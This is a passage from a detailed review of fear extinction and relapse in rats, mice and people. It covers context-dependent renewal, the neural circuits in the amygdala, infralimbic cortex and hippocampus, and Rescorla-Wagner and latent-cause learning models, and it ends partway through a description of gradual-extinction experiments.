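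If some of the original learning survives extinction, an animal should need fewer pairings to relearn the response. Napier and colleagues (1992) trained rabbits to blink at a signal and then extinguished the response. The rabbits relearned it significantly faster than rabbits learned to blink at a new signal, and the experiments ruled out spontaneous recovery and reinstatement as the cause. Researchers have also studied rapid relearning in fear of a place, for example in *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear*.

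But relearning can also be slower than the original learning. Bouton found this for fear in rats, especially after many extinction trials, and other researchers found it for taste aversions. Slow relearning doesn't necessarily mean that the first memory has gone, because Bouton and Swartzentruber found it in experiments that also gave evidence of the original memory. When they moved the rats out of the extinction context, relearning was not as slow. The rats seem to have still remembered extinction during the new pairings.

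Pairings of the cue and the outcome may themselves help an animal remember acquisition. During acquisition, one pairing usually follows another, so a recent pairing becomes part of the context in which the animal expects the next. During extinction, each presentation of the cue alone usually follows another. Ricker and Bouton (1996) tested this in rats, with food as the outcome, by mixing pairings with presentations of the cue alone after extinction. The rats responded strongly on trials that followed a pairing and weakly on trials that followed the cue alone.

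This suggested a treatment in which the experimenter occasionally pairs the cue with the outcome during extinction, so that a single pairing no longer signals more to come. In Bouton's experiments with food, one in eight extinction trials was a pairing. Responding fell less than in ordinary extinction, but later relearning was slower.

Relearning can be fast or slow while the first memory survives, so its speed alone is a poor test of whether extinction has erased anything. Renewal and reinstatement are better evidence, because the fear response returns before the cue has been paired with shock again.

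### Two meanings for one cue

Bouton explains all four effects in the same way. After extinction, the animal retains two meanings for the cue, "shock is coming" and "no shock is coming". It uses context to interpret the cue, as people do with an ambiguous word. In the extinction context, the cue brings the second meaning to mind, and elsewhere it tends to bring the first. Latent-cause models, in which the animal infers the hidden state of the world behind its experiences, offer another explanation of why both memories would last.

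A drug can also serve as the context. In one experiment, rats underwent extinction while on a tranquilliser, and their fear returned once the drug wore off. Bouton also counts time as a context, since both the animal and its surroundings gradually change. On this view, spontaneous recovery is a form of renewal, because the animal meets the cue at a different time from extinction rather than in a different place.

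Several findings support this idea. Brooks and Bouton presented a brief extra signal occasionally during extinction and again just before the later test. The signal reduced spontaneous recovery, presumably by reminding the rats of extinction, and in a separate experiment it also reduced renewal. Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues, in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, cite work in which animals that experienced both a change of place and a lapse of time showed more recovery than animals that experienced only one.

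The same review describes a more direct test by Bouton and García-Gutiérrez. Some rats had extinction trials 4 minutes apart, and others 16 minutes apart. After a 16-minute wait, the response recovered in the first group but not in the second. Both groups had waited equally long, so the recovery seems to have depended on whether the interval was new to them. But the response did not recover when rats used to 16-minute intervals met the cue after only 4 minutes, although this interval was also new, so time does not work quite like a change of chamber.

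Damage to different parts of the brain also affects different kinds of relapse. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf in aging mice* cites one experiment in which damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, abolished reinstatement but left renewal and spontaneous recovery intact. In another, damage to the hippocampus abolished renewal but not reinstatement. The brain evidently does not produce every kind of relapse in the same way, though Bouton's account can still be right about what the animal remembers.

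### Why the second lesson is the fragile one

If the cue has two meanings, a change of context usually weakens the one learned in extinction more than the one learned first. Rats that learn to fear a tone in one chamber are generally almost as afraid of it in another, while extinction carries over much less well. In ABC renewal, rats tested in a neutral third chamber behave more as they learned to in A than as they learned to in B.

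Learning that something will not happen can transfer to new contexts as readily as learning that it will. Bouton and Nelson tested a conditioned inhibitor, a cue that had signalled the absence of an expected outcome from the start, and found that its effect carried over well to new contexts. This is evidence against the idea that animals have a general tendency to treat lessons about safety as local.

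Bouton concludes that extinction depends on context because it is the second thing the animal learns about the cue. Experiments in which fear was learned second support this conclusion. Rats first learned that a tone meant food in one context, then that it meant shock in another. When they returned to the first context, their fear weakened and the food response came back. A similar experiment found the same result after a long delay, without a change of place. Nelson (2002) later found that even a simple association between a cue and an outcome becomes tied to its context if the animal has already learned something else about that cue.

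This rule matters when comparing fear with other kinds of learning. In most fear experiments the danger comes first and the safety second, so some of fear's apparent strength may come from that order. Bouton concludes that one way to help prevent anxiety disorders is to try to ensure that the first things people learn are positive.

The rule is only a tendency, and the original fear can also depend partly on context. Harris and colleagues (2000) found that fear transferred freely between chambers before extinction but depended more on the chamber where it was acquired afterwards. This may be why ABC renewal is weaker than ABA renewal. Gunther and colleagues (1998) found that extinguishing a fear in three chambers instead of one reduced its renewal in a new chamber, though the benefit was smaller when the rats had also acquired the fear in three chambers.

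### Relapse in people

Nelson and colleagues tested for renewal in people while excluding the simpler explanations that Bouton and King had excluded in rats. Participants played a video game in which they fired torpedoes at a spaceship, with fictitious galaxies as the contexts. They learned to stop firing when a coloured sensor warned of an attack that would drain their power. In the first experiment, which had 47 students, responding to the sensor returned when players went back to the galaxy where they had learned about the attacks, after extinction in another. In the second, it returned in a third, neutral galaxy, and the extinction galaxy had not become a general safety signal. The experiments are good evidence that people have the same kind of memory for cues and contexts as rats, but losing power in a game is not very frightening.

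Mystkowski and colleagues (2002) worked with students who were afraid of spiders. Each student had one session of gradual exposure to a tarantula, either in a room or on an outdoor patio, and faced the spider again in both places a week later. Bouton estimated that about 30% of the distress removed by treatment returned in the new place, compared with about 7.5% in the place where treatment had occurred. This is less renewal than most animal experiments show. The students had presumably acquired their fear somewhere else, so the design resembles ABC, which tends to produce weaker effects in rats too. The low figure in the treatment location also suggests that the passage of a week alone brought back little of the fear.

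A brain-imaging experiment may help explain why some people relapse more than others. Bouyeure, Pacheco-Estefan and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct representational properties of cues and contexts shape fear and reversal learning*, showed participants household appliances within short videos of natural scenes. Some appliances came with a shock half the time. The researchers then switched some of the dangerous appliances to safe and some of the safe ones to dangerous. On the second day there were no shocks, but participants still expected them more from some appliances than from others. Fear tended to return more in people whose prefrontal cortex had represented the different scenes more distinctly during the switch. This fits the idea that lessons tied closely to a context fail elsewhere, but the analysis was exploratory and needs repeating.

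Many studies have tested spontaneous recovery in people, but there is no reliable overall figure for it. Anderson and colleagues reviewed 242 studies but did not combine them in a meta-analysis, because the studies differed too much in purpose, procedure and measures. They could not even pool results for ordinary, untreated recovery, because nearly all the studies tested some special treatment or comparison. They also did not preregister the review, meaning they had not publicly fixed their methods in advance. Their review suggests that the usual delay of about 24 hours may produce the strongest effects. They also found differences between patients and healthy people, most clearly in post-traumatic stress disorder, while the results for anxiety were mixed.

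Many studies summarise each person's result as an extinction retention index, which researchers calculate in different ways. Some compare the later test with the end of extinction, and others compare it with acquisition. Suppose the difference between a person's responses to the dangerous and the safe cue is 10 units after acquisition, 2 after extinction and 5 the next day. The response has more than doubled since extinction but is still half what it was after acquisition. Both comparisons are correct, so a researcher who chooses between them after seeing the data has too much freedom to pick the result they prefer.

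Anselme and Güntürkün report that roughly 19 to 62% of patients who at first benefit from exposure therapy later relapse. They cite four sources. One is a paper about bumblebees avoiding flowers that other bees have already visited, which is evidently a mistake, since they cite the same paper for statements about bumblebees elsewhere in the article. The others are a 2013 review of extinction and relapse by Vervliet, Craske and Hermans, a 2022 article by Labrenz and colleagues on avoidance research in psychosomatic medicine, and a 2006 book on fear and learning edited by Craske. Judging by their titles, none of these three is a follow-up study of patients, so the percentages must come from older clinical work. The range may have entered the literature through the 2006 book, the earliest of the three.

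Such a wide range probably reflects differences in disorder, length of follow-up and definition of relapse. It suggests that relapse is common, but its midpoint is not a reliable estimate of the typical risk. Clinical relapse is also weaker evidence about memory than the laboratory effects. A patient whose fear of dogs returns may have met an aggressive dog since therapy ended, whereas an experimenter knows what happened to a rat between extinction and the test.

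### How much survives?

Relapse shows that some of the original learning survives extinction, but not that all of it does. Extinction could weaken the fear memory by, say, a third and also create a second memory that suppresses the rest. Fear would then return whenever the second memory failed, just as it would if the first were intact. Rescorla and Cunningham's explanation of reinstatement is compatible with this, because they propose that a new shock reveals whatever association remains.

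An extinguished cue differs from a cue only weakly associated with shock, even when the two produce the same behaviour. Bouton (1984) compared two cues that rats feared equally little. One had been more frightening before partial extinction. The other had never been extinguished and had been paired with just enough shock to produce that low level of fear. Shocks in the test chamber then increased fear of the first cue but had no effect on fear of the second, so extinction does not merely leave a weak fear that any disturbance amplifies. This is a serious problem for any theory that uses a single number to represent everything the rat knows about a cue. Theorists have since revised the Rescorla-Wagner model to deal with such findings, as the title of *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* indicates.

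Researchers can test whether extinction also weakens the fear memory by comparing renewed fear with the fear of animals that never had extinction. Accounts of the classic experiment, by Bouton and King, disagree. Nelson and colleagues write that the two groups were equally afraid on the first test trial, while Bouton and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that renewed fear does not reach the level seen in animals without extinction. Both may be right if the fear was equal at first and then faded faster in the rats that had undergone extinction.

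Even a clear difference in fear would have two possible explanations. The fear memory might be weaker, or part of the extinction memory might have carried over to the test chamber and reduced the fear. Bouton and colleagues favour something like the second explanation and suggest that extinction is only partly specific to its context. Equal fear would not show that the memory is intact either. Once a rat has stopped pressing the lever, the suppression ratio cannot show any further difference in fear, so a somewhat weakened memory could look intact. Rescorla has argued that the original learning may be perfectly preserved, but these tests cannot distinguish perfect preservation from a modest loss.

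A rat that does not relapse is even harder to interpret, because it may not have encountered the place, delay or reminder that would bring the memory back. So anyone who claims to have erased a fear has to try several ways of reviving it, and even then the strength of the claim depends on how thorough those tests were.

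## How does the brain hold a fear memory and an extinction memory at once?

The brain holds the two memories partly in different nerve cells. In the amygdala and the hippocampus, some cells respond while an animal fears a cue and others respond after extinction. The animal's surroundings influence which group is active. The infralimbic cortex, in the rodent prefrontal cortex, helps suppress the fear response. Experimenters can bring back an extinguished fear by activating the fear cells, or prevent its return by activating the extinction cells, but they still disagree about how extinction suppresses fear.

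### From the tone to freezing

A feared tone excites cells in the basolateral amygdala, and the signal passes through the amygdala's central nucleus to the regions that produce freezing. Extinction could interrupt this chain early, so that the tone no longer excites those cells, or late, so that the cells still fire but the signal does not reach the regions that produce freezing.

One route for a late interruption runs through the intercalated cells, which are inhibitory cells between the basolateral amygdala and the central nucleus. According to *Circadian Rhythms in Fear Conditioning*, the infralimbic cortex excites these cells when an animal recalls extinction, and they inhibit the output of the central nucleus. A brief input can keep intercalated cells firing for tens of seconds, so a short signal from the cortex could suppress freezing throughout a long tone.

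The amygdala and the infralimbic cortex seem to matter at different stages of extinction. Quirk and Mueller (2007), in *Neural Mechanisms of Extinction Learning and Retrieval*, report that blocking the enzyme MAP kinase in the basolateral amygdala stopped fear from falling during the extinction session. Rats that had drugs infused into the infralimbic cortex before the session generally showed a normal fall in fear but recalled extinction poorly the next day. Two of these drugs also impaired recall when given immediately after the session, but not two or four hours later. The infralimbic cortex therefore seems to help turn extinction into a lasting memory soon after the session ends.

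Studies of permanent damage give less consistent results. Rats with infralimbic damage often recall extinction poorly, as Lebrón and colleagues found, but three studies that Quirk and Mueller cite found no effect. Quirk and Mueller trust the drug studies more because other regions may take over after permanent damage.

### Infralimbic cells during recall

Milad and Quirk (2002) recorded from single infralimbic cells in rats that had five tone-shock pairings and, an hour later, 20 tones alone. Freezing rose to 75% during the pairings and fell to 10% during the tones alone. The next day it was 35%, compared with 80% in rats that had no extinction. The cells did not respond to the tone during acquisition or extinction, but they did the next day, about a tenth of a second after it began and mainly in the rats that froze least. Across 12 rats, larger increases in the cells' response were associated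 with less recovery of freezing (r = −0.73). Cells in two neighbouring regions did not show this pattern.

To test whether the firing reduced fear, Milad and Quirk imitated it in rats that had learned to fear the tone but had not gone through extinction. They stimulated the infralimbic cortex electrically for 0.3 seconds near the start of each tone. On the first tone, these rats froze for 60% of the time, compared with 82% for rats that received no stimulation and 90% for rats stimulated between tones. Over the whole session, the three groups averaged 28%, 70% and 73%, in the same order. The rats stimulated during the tones still froze less the next day, without stimulation. Stimulating the neighbouring prelimbic cortex had no effect.

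Later recordings do not fit Milad and Quirk's account. Chang, Berke and Maren (2010), in *Single-Unit Activity in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex during Immediate and Delayed Extinction*, found that infralimbic cells responded to the tone early in extinction and then responded less. At the later test, the cells fired more in rats that had failed to extinguish, the opposite of what the account predicts. In *Amount of fear extinction changes its underlying mechanisms*, the cells responded to the tone after one session of extinction but stopped responding after several. The infralimbic cortex may therefore contribute more to a new extinction memory than to a well-practised one.

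Learning can change how excitable neurons are, as well as how they fire in response to a tone. *Spontaneous Recovery of Fear Reverses Extinction-Induced Excitability of Infralimbic Neurons* describes earlier work in which fear conditioning made infralimbic cells harder to excite and extinction undid this. According to its title, the effect of extinction was reversed when fear recovered over time. In an experiment presented in Science in the Classroom's *Learning to let go*, researchers infused a growth factor, BDNF, into the infralimbic cortex of rats that had learned to fear a tone. The rats showed less fear for up to 48 hours without extinction training, but the original memory survived.

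The evidence that the infralimbic cortex contributes to extinction is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular pattern of firing. The popular view that the prelimbic cortex promotes fear and the infralimbic cortex suppresses it is also open to question. *The Role of the Medial Prefrontal Cortex in the Conditioning and Extinction* (Giustino and Maren, 2015) examines it critically.

### Fear neurons and extinction neurons

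Extinction appears to do more than block the amygdala's output. Herry, Ciocchi and colleagues (2008), in *Switching on and off fear by distinct neuronal circuits*, found that many amygdala cells that respond to a feared tone stop responding to it after extinction. They recorded from 259 cells in the basal nucleus, part of the basolateral amygdala, while mice learned that one tone came with a shock and another did not. To extinguish the fear, they then played the shock-paired tone 24 times without shock in a different chamber.

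Herry and colleagues called about 17% of the cells fear neurons. These began responding to the dangerous tone after acquisition and stopped after extinction, when the tone slightly inhibited them. Another 14%, the extinction neurons, showed no increase after acquisition but responded strongly after extinction. The two kinds were mixed in the same nucleus. During extinction, the extinction neurons became more active one trial before the fear neurons began to respond less, and both changes came before freezing declined.

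In another experiment, mice learned to fear two tones and then underwent extinction for only one. The fear neurons still responded to the other tone but no longer to the extinguished one, and the extinction neurons did the reverse. Extinction had therefore not disabled the fear neurons. These recordings came from only three mice.

A week after extinction, playing the tone in the extinction chamber still activated the extinction neurons. When Herry and colleagues moved the mice to the chamber where they had received the shocks, the extinction neurons stopped responding to the tone, the fear neurons began responding again, and the mice froze. This switch happened within one day, without any new shock.

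The basal nucleus may switch between the memories without storing either of them. Herry and colleagues silenced it temporarily with the drug muscimol. Mice given the drug before extinction kept freezing throughout the session, while mice given it before renewal did not start freezing again. But the drug did not remove fear from mice that had not gone through extinction, or bring fear back in the extinction chamber. The mice seemed unable to switch out of the state they were already in, whether fearful or not.

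This does not settle how necessary the nucleus is for extinction. Quirk and Mueller cite experiments in which rats with permanent damage to the basal nuclei still extinguished fear normally, though other regions may have taken over in those animals too.

The fear and extinction neurons also have different connections. According to *Long-Range Connectivity Defines Behavioral Specificity of Amygdala Neurons*, basal amygdala cells that project to the prelimbic cortex are active when fear is high, whereas those that project to the infralimbic cortex become active during extinction. Experimenters used light to control each pathway separately and showed that the balance between them affects extinction. The amygdala and the prefrontal cortex therefore influence each other, rather than the cortex simply inhibiting the amygdala.

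### How the hippocampus signals context

The hippocampus can affect this balance in at least two ways. Herry and colleagues stimulated it while recording from cells they had already classified. Five of 14 fear neurons responded, but none of nine extinction neurons did. Signals about the place could therefore excite fear neurons directly. But the experiment tested so few cells that it may have missed extinction neurons that receive the same input.

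The second route runs through the infralimbic cortex. *The Basolateral Amygdala* describes work by Marek and colleagues on fibres from the ventral hippocampus that excite inhibitory cells in the infralimbic cortex. Those cells inhibit the infralimbic cells that project to the amygdala. Activating the fibres impaired recall of extinction, and silencing them prevented renewal. A change of place can thus both excite fear neurons and weaken a signal that restrains fear. The two effects may come from the same cells, since in the ABC renewal experiment with rats described earlier, renewal preferentially activated hippocampal cells that project to both the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex.

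The prefrontal cortex also influences the hippocampus, partly through the nucleus reuniens, a small region in the middle of the thalamus. Silencing this region can bring back an extinguished fear even in the extinction chamber. Hassell, Arellano Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal ensembles regulate circuit-induced relapse of extinguished fear*, tested whether this relapse depends on the rat's memory of the place where it was shocked. They blocked NMDA receptors in the hippocampus during acquisition so that the rats did not learn to fear that chamber. Silencing the nucleus reuniens after extinction no longer brought back fear of the tone. This suggests that the region normally helps to prevent retrieval of the hippocampal memory of the place where the shocks happened.

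### Tagging cells and switching them back on

Recordings show which cells are active when an animal is afraid, but not whether those cells cause the fear. Experimenters can test this by tagging cells, using injected viruses that carry genes to make recently active cells produce a protein. A drug in the animal's food prevents tagging, so experimenters remove it for a day or two to tag the cells active in that period. Depending on the protein, they can later activate the tagged cells with light or a second drug.

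Hassell and colleagues tagged cells in the rat hippocampus during acquisition, then gave the rats extinction in another chamber. Reactivating the tagged cells brought back fear of the tone. One control group had tagged cells but received no activating drug. Another received the drug, but its tagged cells had been active in the chamber without shocks. These controls make it unlikely that the drug itself, or activity in any group of hippocampal cells, caused the fear. In another experiment, the researchers tagged cells active after extinction and reactivated them while silencing the nucleus reuniens. This prevented the relapse that silencing otherwise causes.

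Experiments in mice support the same conclusion. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* describes work by Lacagnina and colleagues on the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. Activating cells tagged during acquisition made mice freeze even without a fear cue, while activating cells tagged during extinction reduced freezing.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Extinction-restraint intervention eradicates fear memory encoded in BLA engram cells*, applied the method to the basolateral amygdala. After three days of extinction, shining light on the cells tagged during acquisition still made mice freeze. In a separate test, some mice received three shocks without the tone. The next day they feared the tone more than mice that had received no new shocks, and the tone activated more of their tagged cells. This comparison is flawed because the groups also differed in how familiar they were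 with the test chamber. The mice without new shocks had spent the shock session there, while the others were elsewhere.

Activating cells with light shows that they can still produce freezing, but it bypasses the synapses through which the tone normally reaches them, and those synapses might have weakened during extinction. The renewal recordings by Herry and colleagues are more informative about those synapses, because the tone itself excited the fear neurons again. Together, tagging and recording are strong evidence that much of the fear circuit survives extinction, though neither measures how much of the original learning is left.

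Extinction also does not simply return the brain to its state before the fear. Silva, Burns and Gräff (2018), in *A cFos activation map of remote fear memory attenuation*, gave mice extinction training a month after they had learned to fear a chamber, then measured cFos, a protein that cells make after being active. The basolateral amygdala, prelimbic cortex, nucleus reuniens and parts of the ventral hippocampus were about as active at the end of extinction as when other mice first recalled the fear. A familiar, harmless chamber did not produce this activity. The circuit therefore does not go quiet once the mice stop freezing, but cFos counts across a whole region cannot distinguish fear neurons from extinction neurons.

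### What the infralimbic memory contains

During extinction, an animal might learn something specific, such as that this tone no longer brings a shock, or something more general, that what it expects after the tone will not come. *Backward conditioning reveals flexibility in infralimbic cortex inhibitory memories* (Lingawi, Chieng and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for the more general kind.

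Lingawi and colleagues made infralimbic cells in rats sensitive to light and activated them during each tone of a short extinction session. This always reduced freezing while the light was on. In the first experiment, the rats were still less afraid at a later test without light only if they had already been through extinction with that tone before learning to fear it again. Lingawi and colleagues infer that stimulation strengthened an existing memory, which the other rats didn't have.

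They then replaced the earlier extinction with backward conditioning, in which the tone starts five seconds after a shock instead of before it. After enough repetitions, the tone signals a period without shock. The rats later learned to fear the tone through ordinary conditioning, then had a short extinction session. Infralimbic stimulation during that session again reduced fear lastingly, but not if the backward training had used a light instead of the tone. In a separate experiment, rats froze less at a light they had learned to fear when the backward-trained tone came with it, which confirmed that the tone could inhibit fear.

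Backward conditioning with food gave the most surprising result. The tone began shortly after the rats had collected food, so it signalled that no more was coming. The rats then learned to fear the tone, and stimulation during extinction again had a lasting benefit. Learning about the absence of food had helped them learn about the absence of shock. Familiarity with the tone could not explain the benefit, because it did not appear in rats for which the tone had signalled food.

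| What the rats learned first about the tone | Did infralimbic stimulation during later fear extinction have a lasting benefit? |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond ordinary fear conditioning | No |
| It came without the expected shock (extinction) | Yes |
| It followed shock | Yes |
| It followed food | Yes |
| It came before food | No |

The infralimbic memory thus appears to be specific to the cue but not to whether the missing event was good or bad. Some of the groups had only six to nine rats, but the same pattern appeared in several experiments. It is less certain that the memory is stored in the infralimbic cortex itself, because stimulation there might strengthen a memory stored elsewhere.

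Lingawi and colleagues' results also conflict with those of Milad and Quirk, whose stimulated rats kept their benefit the next day although they had never had extinction before. The experiments used different kinds of stimulation, and Lingawi and colleagues deliberately kept their extinction sessions short, which may explain the difference.

### Inhibition, competition or stopped retrieval?

These findings allow three accounts of how extinction reduces fear. In the first, the infralimbic cortex and the intercalated cells inhibit the fear circuit, which explains why stimulating the cortex can reduce freezing at the first tone. The simplest version of this account, in which they block only the amygdala's output, does not explain why fear neurons further upstream stop responding to the tone.

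The second account is that a memory of safety competes with the memory of danger. Extinction neurons and the tagged extinction cells in the hippocampus are good candidates for part of the safety memory. The competition could work through inhibition if extinction neurons quieten fear neurons through nearby inhibitory cells, but Herry and colleagues did not establish how the two kinds of neuron affect each other.

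In *Prefrontal-hippocampal interactions supporting the extinction of emotional memories*, Anderson and Floresco (2021) propose a third account, the retrieval-stopping hypothesis. They suggest that when a cue starts to bring back the memory of a bad experience that no longer matters, the prefrontal cortex stops the retrieval by suppressing activity in the hippocampus and the amygdala. With repetition, the memory comes to mind less easily and becomes less unpleasant.

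Their main evidence comes from people who learn pairs of words, such as "ordeal" and "roach". Later, people see the first word in green if they should recall its partner and in red if they should keep the partner out of mind. At first, the unwanted word typically comes to mind anyway on about 60% of the red trials, but repeated practice at suppressing it cuts this by nearly half. People later recall suppressed words less well than words they weren't reminded of in the meantime, even when tested with a new clue. Brain scans during the task show activity in the right side of the prefrontal cortex and reduced activity in the hippocampus.

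It is uncertain whether extinction uses this process. Rats are not instructed to stop remembering, and Anderson and Floresco accept that extinction in invertebrates may be automatic. They argue that mammals may start stopping retrieval on their own once fear is useless and harmful. The hypothesis fits Hassell and colleagues' finding that the nucleus reuniens suppresses a hippocampal memory. But suppressed words are harder to recall even with a new clue, whereas an extinguished fear can return at nearly full strength in a new place. Anderson and Floresco could reply that stopping retrieval takes effort and so does not work equally well in every context.

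The accounts are compatible, and each may describe a different part of the circuit. An extinction memory could help the animal recognise that a cue is safe, the prefrontal cortex could then limit retrieval of the old memory, and the intercalated cells could reduce any remaining fear. Fear experiments in rodents directly support the first and last steps, but the evidence for deliberate or effortful stopping of retrieval comes mostly from studies of people recalling words and pictures.

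### How far do the rodent results apply to people?

Researchers cannot tag and reactivate memory cells in people, but they can record from electrodes that surgeons have placed deep in the brain to locate the source of epileptic seizures. *Representational dynamics during extinction of fear memories in the human brain* (Pacheco-Estefan, Bouyeure and colleagues, 2025) reports such recordings from 49 patients. The patients saw three electrical devices, two of which could be followed by a fearful face and a loud scream. During extinction, one of the two became safe while the other stayed dangerous. Each phase used different background videos, as in an ABC experiment.

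During extinction, theta activity (roughly 4 to 12 cycles a second) in the amygdala was stronger for safe devices than for the dangerous one, based on data from 32 patients. The difference appeared between 1.18 and 1.75 seconds after the device came on screen. Activity rose above its average for the device that had become safe and fell below it for the one that was still dangerous. Pacheco-Estefan and colleagues interpret this as a safety signal.

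They also found signs of competition between memories. In 16 patients, the more distinctly the lateral prefrontal cortex represented the different videos during extinction, the more the brain's later response to the newly safe device resembled acquisition rather than extinction. When the response looked more like extinction, patients rated that device as safer. Yet at the final test, patients on average rated it no more threatening than the device that had always been safe. The brain patterns therefore suggest a mechanism for renewal, but the patients showed no clear renewal of fear of that device.

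A second study, *Adaptive shifts in amygdala–hippocampal theta coupling govern aversive learning and extinction* (Sonkusare, Ding and colleagues, 2026), complicates the idea that theta signals safety. The researchers showed 30 patients, 18 of whom had electrodes in the amygdala, a triangle before unpleasant pictures and a circle before neutral ones. During learning, amygdala theta was stronger for the triangle. The next day, when no pictures followed, it was weaker for the triangle than for the circle. If theta marked newly learned safety, the triangle should have produced at least as much theta as the circle. The studies used different tasks, and unpleasant pictures are much milder than shocks, so theta may reflect something else that changes between learning and extinction.

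Larger studies of healthy people suggest that the same regions are involved, but don't show the same cell-by-cell mechanism. Gomes, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting individual differences of fear and cognitive learning and extinction*, scanned more than 500 people and compared the connections between brain regions with how well each person learned. Physical connections involving the amygdala and the anterior cingulate cortex predicted better extinction. The predictions carried over between experiments with unpleasant events, such as shocks, and a task in which people learned which foods supposedly caused stomach ache, so the network seems to serve more than fear. These correlations cannot show which region controls which.

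The prefrontal cortex is the hardest part to match between rodents and humans. Researchers usually compare the rodent infralimbic cortex with part of the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes. Milad and Quirk cite scans in which patients with post-traumatic stress disorder showed reduced activity there when reminded of their trauma. But Pacheco-Estefan and colleagues found their context effect in the lateral prefrontal cortex, and studies of stopped retrieval also point mainly to lateral regions. People may use these lateral regions to control fear in ways that rats do not, in addition to the mechanisms the two species share.

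## What decides whether an animal revises an old memory or forms a new one?

According to one influential theory, whether an animal revises an old memory or forms a new one depends on how abruptly the world changes. If danger fades slowly, each safe experience differs only a little from what the animal expects, so it revises the old memory. If danger stops all at once, the animal infers that it is in a new situation and forms a new memory, which leaves the old one largely unchanged. Several experiments with rats support this. Similar experiments with people have given mixed results, and a rival theory explains some findings better.

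### One number for each cue

The Rescorla-Wagner rule, the formal version of the view that extinction erases fear, cannot form a second memory, because it keeps only one number, V, for each cue. With the learning rate α at 0.5, each trial closes half the gap between V and the outcome λ, which is 1 for a shock and 0 for none:

| Trial | V before | Outcome (λ) | Prediction error | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
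| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0 | −0.44 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0 | −0.22 | 0.11 |

Under this rule, extinction reverses acquisition. V changes only when the cue is present, so neither a month's rest nor a shock without the tone should affect it. A rat that finishes extinction with V at 0.11 should still be at 0.11 on any later test, so it should never relapse.

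Theorists have kept much of the rule anyway because it explains other results well. When several cues occur together, the animal's expectation is the sum of their strengths, so a tone that already predicts the shock blocks learning about a new light. The rule also explains overexpectation, which Cochran and Cisler (2019) describe in *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning*. If an animal learns about two cues separately and then meets them together, it expects twice the usual outcome. It gets only the usual outcome, so both cues lose strength even though the outcome still occurs.

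Treating the chamber as a second cue would explain some relapse, but not the renewal that Bouton and King found in rats with no measurable fear of the chamber.

### An old cause or a new one?

When an experimenter switches off the shocks, a rat may infer from what it experiences that something has changed. In latent-cause models, the learner groups its experiences by the hidden cause that seems to have produced them, and each cause has its own association between tone and shock. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, an animal modifies an old memory when it attributes old and new observations to the same cause, and forms a new memory when it infers a new cause.

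The learner starts with a prior, its belief about the cause before it knows how the trial will turn out. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, give the standard version. On trial t, a cause that has already accounted for n earlier trials has a prior probability of

n / (t − 1 + a),

and an entirely new cause has a prior probability of

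a / (t − 1 + a).

The parameter a, which is distinct from the learning rate α, sets how readily the learner infers a new cause. A cause becomes more probable the more often the learner has used it to explain earlier observations, but a new cause always remains possible.

The learner then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each cause's prior by the probability that the cause would produce what just happened, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

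As an illustration, suppose that a is 1 and that the learner begins by treating every possible shock probability as equally likely. It has attributed all ten trials so far to one cause, and on the eleventh the tone comes without a shock. The priors are 10/11 for the old cause and 1/11 for a new one. After s shocks in ten trials, the learner estimates the chance of another shock from the old cause as (s + 1)/12. If every trial brought a shock, that chance is 11/12, so the chance of an omission is 1/12. A new cause, about which the learner knows nothing, has a 1/2 chance of producing an omission.

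| | Shocks on all 10 earlier trials | Shocks on 5 of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Old cause | 10/11 × 1/12 = 0.076 | 10/11 × 1/2 = 0.455 |
| New cause | 1/11 × 1/2 = 0.045 | 1/11 × 1/2 = 0.045 |
| Probability that the omission has a new cause | 0.375 | 0.09 |

The same omission is about four times as likely to suggest a new cause if every earlier trial had included a shock. This may be why animals that received a shock or reward on only some acquisition trials usually extinguish more slowly, since the start of extinction is harder for them to notice.

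The result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Song and colleagues assume that a new cause produces shocks only 5% of the time, because shocks are rare in ordinary life. Changing only that assumption in the illustration raises the result from 0.375 to 0.53. The result after one trial is also not final. In their simulations of ordinary extinction, which use a fuller model, the belief that acquisition and extinction had different causes became dominant over the session.

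### How two causes produce relapse

Once the learner has inferred a dangerous cause and a safe one, its fear of the tone depends on how likely it thinks each cause is to be active. The expected chance of shock is the average of the tone's strength under the two causes, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the strength is 0.875 under the dangerous cause and 0 under the safe one. If the learner gives the dangerous cause a 5% chance at the end of extinction, the expected chance of shock is about 0.04. If a month later it considers both causes equally likely, the expected chance rises to 0.44, so fear returns even though the learner has learned nothing more about the tone.

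An unexpected shock or a return to the chamber where the shocks happened has a similar effect, because either is evidence that the dangerous cause is active again. Ordinary extinction leaves the old memory largely intact because the learner attributes most of the missing shocks to the safe cause, so they hardly weaken the tone's association with shock under the dangerous one. Bouton's account also gives the cue two meanings, but latent-cause models add a rule for when the animal forms the second, which can happen without any visible change of place.

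It is less clear where in the brain this inference might happen. *The hippocampus as a generative model* proposes that the hippocampus helps construct new latent causes. Part of the evidence is that renewal after abrupt extinction is absent in young rats and in adult rats with hippocampal damage. But an animal that could not form a second cause should not show reinstatement either, and in one experiment mentioned earlier, hippocampal damage abolished renewal but left reinstatement intact. A simpler explanation would be that the damage makes it hard to tell places apart.

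### Making the shocks rarer

If an abrupt change protects the old memory, a gradual one should let the animal revise it. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*. Rats received three pairings of a 20-second tone with a half-second shock of 0.7 milliamperes. The next day, in the same chamber, they heard the tone 24 times. The standard group received no shocks that day. Shocks became less frequent in the gradual group, following tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, and more frequent in the reverse group, following tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15. In all three groups, the last nine tones came without a shock.

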